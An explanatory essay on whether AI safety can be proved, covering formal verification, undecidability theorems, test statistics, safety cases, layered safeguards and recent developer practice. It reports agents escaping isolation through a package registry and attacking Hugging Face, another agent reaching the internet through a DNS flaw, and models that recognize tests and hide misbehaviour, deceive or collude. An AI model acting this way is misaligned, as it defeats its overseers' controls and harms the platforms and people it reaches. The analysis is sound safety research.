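A software example is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created the Lean language, describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. However, compression has an unusually clear specification, since decompressing a file must return the original.

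Checking is a little less simple than the 300-line example suggests. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Lean accepted the "disproof" because of a bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it also passed an outdated version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

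Lean now comes with four additional checkers. de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. This breaks Tegmark and Omohundro's rule against AI-written checkers, though Lean's official checker verified the consistency proof. Using several independent checkers is a reasonable substitute for the rule, because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each one.

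The specification is a harder problem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A safety specification is more likely to be too weak, and then the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake. For example, an AI could prove that a medical device never gives an overdose by designing one that never gives the drug.

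Even in mathematics, where experts largely agree on definitions, people struggle to check what AI has proved. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Another company's AI has proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity when translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean. Words like "harm" and "consent" are much less precise than mathematical prose, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't define them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs.

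The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus finds that quantitative verification is neither common nor practical for the leading AI systems, and that current methods can't give strong assurances about how those systems behave. But it identifies a use for proofs about particular properties of AI-written code and of the software that contains a model, and ARIA now funds similar work.

Supporters of a proof requirement can accept that assessment and still want the requirement. They think a developer who can't prove a system safe has a reason not to run it, and Tegmark and Omohundro think anyone who proposes another method should explain how it guarantees success. If applied today, the requirement would keep the leading general systems switched off. It would allow a grid controller or a compression program if people had written the right specification.

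## The argument that full safety guarantees are unavailable

Some researchers argue that nobody could meet a general requirement to prove that AI systems are safe. Their arguments range from theorems about all possible programs to the practical limits of today's tools, and the theorems rule out less than people often suppose.

### No procedure can judge every program

The best-known theorem concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses his result to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will harm people.

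Suppose somebody had such a procedure, called Harm. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I with no connection to the outside world and then, if T stops, does something harmful. HaltHarm is dangerous exactly when T stops:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes if and only if T halts on I.

Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, the procedure Harm can't exist. An AI agent is a program too, so no procedure can correctly judge whether each possible agent is harmful.

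*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. Mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

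Anyone can confirm that a program is dangerous by running it until it does harm, but a harmless run shows only that it has done no harm so far. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, prove that help from an AI does not remove this asymmetry, however good the AI is at guessing which inputs will cause trouble. Any search for attacks that eventually gives up will miss infinitely many unsafe programs, because there is no general way to tell whether searching longer would find an attack.

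Strictly speaking, Turing's theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker could in principle examine them all. But 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that no shortcut works for every program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In the worst case, a checker that is always right must therefore take about as long as the program is allowed to run.

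### Proving particular systems safe

Engineers can still prove that particular programs are safe. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step the program can take, and rules out harm. For example, a pump may be allowed to deliver at most 10 milligrams of a drug from each cartridge. Its program keeps a running total, starting at 0, and releases a dose only if the new total would be 10 or less. The total therefore never exceeds 10, however long the pump runs, and an engineer can prove this by checking only the starting value and a single step.

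A powerful AI could choose the doses without affecting the proof, as long as it couldn't change or bypass the pump's program. This is a good reason to prefer limited designs, because if a system has only a few ways to act, a short program can control them all, and engineers are more likely to find an invariant for that program.

The controls have to cover every route out. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim report that the agents got out through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. A proof that the other exits were secure would not have stopped them.

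*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI from components and operations already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), points out that an ordinary neural network always halts, because each answer takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. A program can then check the answer against a rule and replace it with a harmless default if it breaks the rule. However, an agent that calls the network in a loop may never stop, so its safety can be undecidable. The proposed remedy is a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This makes the agent's safety decidable, but checking it may be impractical, and somebody still has to write the rule.

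A method that accepts only programs proven safe will reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any checker that never certifies an unsafe one. The program searches for the checker's certificate of the program's safety, and takes an unsafe action, such as opening a safe, if it finds one. A certificate would make the program dangerous, so the checker never issues one. The program therefore never takes the action, so it is safe even though the checker never certifies it.

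Rejecting such oddities loses little. The Linux kernel already refuses certain extension programs unless it can prove them safe. Pérez-Acle also tested 483,641 very short programs using methods that give a verdict only when they have proof. The methods determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. Cruder rules reject more safe systems. A rule that allowed only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere admitted 72% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47% of those with five.

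Kang and Kim note that some safe programs cannot be proved safe within a given mathematical theory. This weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that an attacker may be able to exploit any system whose safety has no proof. Gödel's theorem implies that these programs fail under some interpretation of the theory's axioms, but the failure would require an input or a running time larger than every ordinary number, which no real attacker could supply.

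Alfonseca and colleagues don't think restricted programs can solve the problem for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. That may be true of its reasoning, but its actions could still be restricted. For example, its only output could be designs that people test before using. Whether it would then be useful enough is a practical question that Turing's theorem doesn't settle.

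### Other impossibility results

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 theorems and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people trying to control them, cannot do, and sorts them into five classes.

| Class | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite set of rules can't settle every question | Turing's theorem on the halting problem |
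| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a person planned badly or wanted something unusual |
| Induction | A finite amount of data fits many explanations | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method performs equally well |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem, by which no way of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions |
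| Intractability | An answer exists but takes too many resources to reach | Some functions that a deep neural network computes efficiently would need an exponentially larger shallow one |

They conclude that the deductive results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is right about a guarantee that covers every program or every possible threat. It is too strong if it also rules out a proof that one program has one stated property under stated assumptions, such as the pump's. The results also don't exclude a probability bound of, say, one in a million.

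The indistinguishability example raises a different problem for Omohundro's plan to have early AI systems model human values for use in later specifications. If designers can't use human behaviour to separate what people want from how well they pursue it, even a complete record of it would not be enough. They would have to add assumptions about how people make decisions.

Yampolskiy's earlier paper on controllability argues more broadly that humanity can't both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control, which differ in how an AI system responds when a person tells it to turn off the heating on a freezing night. Under explicit control, it does exactly that, even if the pipes freeze. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and leaves enough heat to protect the pipes. Under aligned control, it infers that the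 person is too warm in bed and cools only the bedroom. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run.

The proof covers only explicit control and relies on orders that refer to themselves. No system can follow the order "disobey this order", for example, because obeying it would mean disobeying it. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the same proof applies to people, and even to a person's control over themselves. People supervise one another reasonably well despite this, so the proof is little evidence of how dangerous an AI system would be. It can't by itself support the permanent ban on superintelligence that Yampolskiy now advocates.

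Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also sets a very high standard. It argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. Safety doesn't always require predictability. We can know that the pump will stay within its limit without predicting which dose the AI will choose.

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of each property. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. A trusted system is one that people assume to be accurate. A system with human-level reasoning always matches or exceeds human ability. The conflict matters for general AI, but developers of a limited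 system give up human-level reasoning from the start.

### From the proof to the world

A proof about a program protects people only if several other things are true. Kang and Kim list four that the proof itself does not establish: the program that checks the proof must be sound, the mathematical theory must be consistent, the formal definition must capture what people mean by safety, and the deployed system must match its description. For AI, the definition of safety and the description of the system are the hardest to get right.

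*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate the gap between verified software and a guaranteed outcome. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not cause it to fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of that risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

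Dickson's harder example is the DNA synthesizer, which Tegmark and Omohundro would allow to run only with a proof of safety. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating several years in a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares meeting the proposal's demands to making a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

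Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. A model can leave many details open, provided it never excludes something that could happen. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could pair each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. They would need to model only a tiny patch of cell membrane for each pair. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

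This is a good answer for infection, which is only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that somebody could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools. A sequence that made bacteria produce a toxin would pass Ammann's test too. Biologists could add these cases to the specification, but they couldn't prove that the list was complete. This difficulty doesn't arise in the undecidability theorems because they start with a defined harm. Alfonseca and colleagues treat harm as an explicit operation in the program, and Pérez-Acle uses the opening of a safe as the harm.

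Proving that a program resists attack is easier than proving that it will never damage anything else, because the second proof would have to account for undiscovered faults in other people's software.

Harm is even harder to define when it depends on what people believe. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead if someone presents it out of context. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor subject for this method, and recommends it for well-understood, non-chaotic fields such as electricity grids and supply chains. But she also wants to use it to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that was sure to cover every real possibility.

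One of Ammann's proposals would limit manipulation without such a model. The AI would have to prove that its answer was the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or withhold it, so it could influence people through at most one bit of information. This could work for a calculation with a single solution, but it would rule out most advice and all ordinary conversation.

### What testing can establish

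Testing can put a number on the risk without a model of the world. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even that rate may be too high for a popular service, because 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 daily failures.

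Three million trials may be feasible for a chatbot that answers in seconds, if software can detect failures. For an agent whose tasks take a day each, they would take more than 8,000 years of running time. A thousand copies working in parallel would still need eight years, and the developer would have replaced the model by then.

The trials must also resemble real use, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If one string of 20 letters makes a model ignore its safeguards, random testing has practically no chance of finding it, but anyone who discovers it can use it every time. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, a test of 128 steps caught every program known to be unsafe in a sample of 2.2 million random programs. But another program, written for the purpose, first opened the safe at step 1,001, so a test of 1,000 steps would have passed it. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment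 from which its agents escaped in July 2026, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws.

A model that recognizes tests breaks the inference altogether. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate p in real use but never in a trial that it recognizes, and that it recognizes a fraction r of the trials. Only the remaining (1 − r)n trials provide any evidence, so the upper bound rises to

3 / ((1 − r)n).

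If the model recognizes 99% of the trials as tests, testers need 300 million trials instead of three million, and no number is enough if it recognizes them all. The testers don't know what fraction it recognizes, and a model that hides its misbehaviour may also hide its ability to recognize tests.

Many narrow systems avoid this difficulty. A model that predicts protein structures receives the same kind of input in a test as in laboratory use, and nothing in that input shows whether it is part of a test. Collecting a representative sample of proteins is also much easier than sampling everything people might ask a general assistant.

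### What verification tools can handle

Engineers can try to verify a neural network for every input in some range instead of sampling inputs. Researchers compare their tools for this in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of problems. The field has since attracted more entrants, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls neural-network verification "an open problem".

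In a typical problem, the tool receives an image classifier, one image, and a small number ε. It must either prove that no change of up to ε in the pixel values alters the classifier's answer, or find a change that does. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into cases.

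The number of cases can grow very quickly. A common type of network unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Each unit whose input might have either sign can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Tighter limits let the tool settle many cases at once but take longer to calculate.

The 2026 problems include networks that help aircraft avoid collisions and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The standard version of VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. The tools can't necessarily answer every question about the networks included. The organisers run each tool on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor, and allow no more than six hours for a whole set of problems. A company with a data centre could do more, but extra computers are of limited help when the number of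 cases grows exponentially.

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many tools model networks with exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for this, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it meets the original conditions exactly. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

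The properties verified in the competition are also much simpler than the ones people want from general AI. An engineer can express "small changes to this image don't alter the label" as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to do the same for "this model never helps anyone build a weapon". Even a verifier fast enough for the largest language models would need that kind of formal specification. A small controller with a few sensors is a much better candidate for verification because it is smaller and its safety properties are easier to specify.

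## The case for reducing risk that cannot be certified away

Nobody can yet prove that leading AI systems are safe, but developers can make them less dangerous. Supporters of partial risk reduction think this is worth doing even when nobody can say how much danger remains. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies the idea to policy, encouraging governments to establish agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good".

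### The expected-value argument

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A safeguard costs c and removes a fraction f of the probability. It lowers the expected loss by f × p × L, so it is worth buying if

f × p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (f × L).

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a quarter of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 2,500. An engineer who puts that probability at 1% would expect the safeguard to save $25 billion, and one who puts it at 20% would expect it to save $500 billion, so both should buy it. They don't need a certificate for the system, or even a good estimate of the probability, as long as they are confident that it is above 1 in 2,500.

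The engineers still need some idea of f, the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes. If it removed only 1%, the break-even probability would rise to 1%, and the first engineer would have no clear reason to buy it. The fraction also has to include side effects, because a safeguard that gave a company false confidence could raise the risk overall, as critics of partial measures fear.

The calculation assumes the system will run with or without the safeguard, so it doesn't settle whether the system should run. By the second engineer's estimate, the safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. That leaves an expected loss of $1.5 trillion, which could be a good reason to keep the system switched off. Supporters often reply that if one company holds back, another will go ahead. If so, a company's only real choice may be whether to add the safeguard, but a government that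 could stop every company could also choose whether any such system runs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines this argument with a more ambitious one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

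Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects that doing so would also take an international agreement. The expected-value argument supports the claim that each reduction is worth having, but not that the total will be enough. Lifland and Amodei can agree on the first claim and still disagree on the second.

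### Tolerable risk in other industries

Other dangerous industries also operate without eliminating all risk. British law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call the resulting standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

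The ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable") is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A precaution that costs $30 billion and prevents an expected loss of $25 billion fails a cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, a company would probably still have to adopt it, because the cost is only slightly greater than the benefit.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, combines this duty with numerical limits. As a guide, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and one above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A company whose risk falls between these limits may operate if it keeps that risk as low as reasonably practicable.

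The precedent therefore gives only limited support to partial risk reduction. It shows that a serious regulator can accept some remaining risk and keep pressing companies to reduce it. But the regulator weighs costs against benefits only when the risk is below the upper limit. If an AI company can't show that its system's risk is below that limit, the precedent supports requiring the company to add safeguards, but not allowing it to run the system.

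Engineers in older industries can often show how likely a failure is because they have records of past failures. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study the crashes. Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers estimate it from the failure records of pumps, valves and backup generators. A type of pump that failed once in 10,000 starts last year will probably do about as well next year.

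AI developers have no comparable record. A monitor that caught 99% of one model's harmful actions may catch a much smaller share of its successor's. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers freeze aircraft software after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining and new tools. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not control when the model changes. Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards beforehand.

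Investigating smaller failures improves particular safeguards, much as investigating near misses makes aviation safer. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI rebuilt the systems that isolate its research models. But these investigations don't show how often catastrophes will happen, because each incident involves a different model in a different setting, and nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed.

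### Limits as evidence in a safety case

A safety case lets a developer set out what it knows without claiming a complete guarantee. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and divided safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "this system cannot reach the internet". Evidence might be a test result, and an argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

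One of their categories is the capability-limited claim, that a system is safe because of something it cannot do. They say such claims need an inspection of whatever enforces the limit, or tests by people trying to defeat it. The last column gives one possible check for each kind of limit.

| What is limited | Example of a claim | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The system cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment | Trace every connection between the system and the equipment |
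| Access | It cannot connect to outside databases or the internet | Attack the network boundary from inside |
| Tools | It can run only approved tools in an isolated environment | Try to run other tools, and to misuse the approved ones |
| Types of data | It handles text but not images, audio or video | Inspect its inputs and outputs |
| Knowledge | It cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved body of information | Have experts question it on excluded subjects |
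| Goals | It cannot start tasks or change settings without explicit instructions | Look for actions that nobody requested during long runs |

The first four limits are outside the model, in its connections and software. The last two depend on the model itself.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records and claims that the model cannot send them to outsiders because the system has no outside connection. The hospital supports this claim with a diagram of the network and a report from testers who tried to get out of it. It can do this without knowing whether the model intends to leak the records, because the claim depends on the network, which engineers know how to inspect.

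This argument covers only one harm. A summary that leaves out an allergy could still kill a patient, so the hospital also needs a claim about accuracy, with its own evidence. A complete safety case combines several such arguments.

The argument also needs more premises when the model could do serious damage without its restrictions. Lee and colleagues' example adds two: that nobody will modify the system so that it can use its dangerous abilities, and that nobody will steal the model's weights. The company's security then becomes part of the safety case, since a thief would not keep the restrictions.

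Claims about the model itself are harder to support. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a model cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and the evidence is that it refuses dangerous requests in every scenario tested. But a model that refuses may still be able to help, and a user who can retrain it may remove the refusals. How reliably developers can remove an ability is a separate technical question.

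The review also found that many safety cases rest on the claim that a system is no worse than some baseline, without establishing that the baseline is safe. For example, if the baseline is always the previous version and a new version passes when its failure rate is at most 5% higher, ten updates could raise the failure rate by 63% without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this buildup, but the original would still have to be safe enough.

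Many of the studies don't specify how recent or independent the evidence should be, and at most 10% connect the claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues want every safety case to identify the changes that require a new assessment. For the hospital, these would include giving its model an email account.

Even a well-made case has to specify how much risk is acceptable. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a system passes because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. Both numbers could be useful for ranking systems. But unless someone has connected the score to the frequency of actual harm, the limit can't serve the same purpose as the Health and Safety Executive's limits.

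### The arithmetic of layers

How much defence in depth reduces risk depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers: the model's training, a filter and a human reviewer. Each layer fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards are then as good as one that works 99.9% of the time.

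But one cause may defeat them all. A new kind of request might look harmless to the model, the filter and the reviewer alike. If such a cause is present with probability c, and each layer otherwise fails independently with probability q, then

P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c)q³.

If c is 5% and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, q is about 5.3% and the total failure probability is about 5.01%. This is about 50 times the figure for independent layers, even though each layer's own failure rate is the same in both cases.

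Testing the layers separately can't show how often they all fail together. If testers know only that each of the three layers fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Testers have to attack the layers together to narrow that range, and they have to include the kinds of attack that might defeat every layer.

Under the formula, a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 5%, while one that failed half the time for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 2.5%. An unreliable safeguard can therefore reduce risk more than a much better one that shares the weaknesses of the others. For limited-purpose AI, this favours combining different kinds of limits, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model and withholding internet access.

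### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how much the weaknesses of actual safety techniques overlap. By their figures, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time and always fail together are worse than one that fails 1% of the time.

They chose seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the ones they prefer. In training from AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

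In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside the model associated with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems. Training then puts their combined skill into one stronger system, and the process repeats. The seventh technique is Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

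- **Cost:** developers won't accept the expense or the loss of performance that the technique involves.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend that they share people's aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
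- **Difficult judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

For each pair, they reasoned from published research about whether the condition could make the technique fail. "Yes" means that it could.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult judging | Generalization |
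|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

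The three techniques that fit most easily into current training have almost the same weaknesses. A developer that already uses human and AI feedback would gain little protection from adding weak-to-strong generalization, because the same five conditions could still defeat all three. Adding representation engineering would help with three of the five, leaving deception and generalization, and adding debate would help with deception. Generalization would then be the only condition that could still defeat every technique in the set, and Scientist AI is the only technique in the table that avoids it.

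Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. They also favour Scientist AI, but expect systems trained that way to be considerably less capable for the foreseeable future. A private company would therefore have a strong incentive to use a different approach. They suggest a publicly funded project might be better placed to accept the lower capability.

The table records reasoned judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries could easily change. Iterated amplification gets a "No" for deception and collusion, but they write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Scientist AI gets an "Unclear" for extreme capability, which they describe in the text as a failure condition for it.

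The table also doesn't give a value for c, the probability of a common cause. A "Yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the chance could be 1% or 90%. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception but fail against different deceptive models. Cost also differs from the other conditions because it makes developers avoid a technique but doesn't stop the technique from working.

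The analysis leaves out monitoring, testing and deployment restrictions, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the methods it covers. It is therefore better evidence about the danger of relying on training alone than about a large company's full set of safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic are doing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies defence in depth to a model from training to public release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for anything unusual.

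The balance of safeguards changes as the model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on training alone to prevent harm. Employees later use the model outside isolation, where it may reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so safety then depends more on the model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each move.

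An incident on 20 September shows how the layers can work together. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which matches internet names to addresses. The isolation had failed, but the monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Even so, about two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job.

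OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access. Its monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If both work as described, most of the remaining delay will come from noticing the problem, and a quick stop will not help against behaviour that the monitors miss.

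日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI tests its isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to break out. This test is demanding and costs much less than hiring enough human experts. But those models may all miss the same flaws, so outside testers remain valuable even if they are less skilled.

OpenAI does not yet claim to have full safety cases for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears that safety cases would become a stamp of approval for dangerous work.

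In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next language model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. The main purpose of the delay is to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

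It would barely delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

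Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

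These figures measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, not how much safer Anthropic might become in six weeks. Better protection for the weights could prevent a theft even if the next model arrived only three days later. The estimates are a strong objection to treating the pretraining delay as a way to slow AI progress, but a weaker objection to the security work.

### Preparing for failures

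All these measures are meant to prevent harm, but risk also depends on how severe the harm is. If a safeguard halves the probability of a disaster and better preparation halves the damage, the expected loss falls to a quarter. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus gives preparation more weight by adding societal resilience as a fourth main research area, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control after deployment, because growing numbers of incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough.

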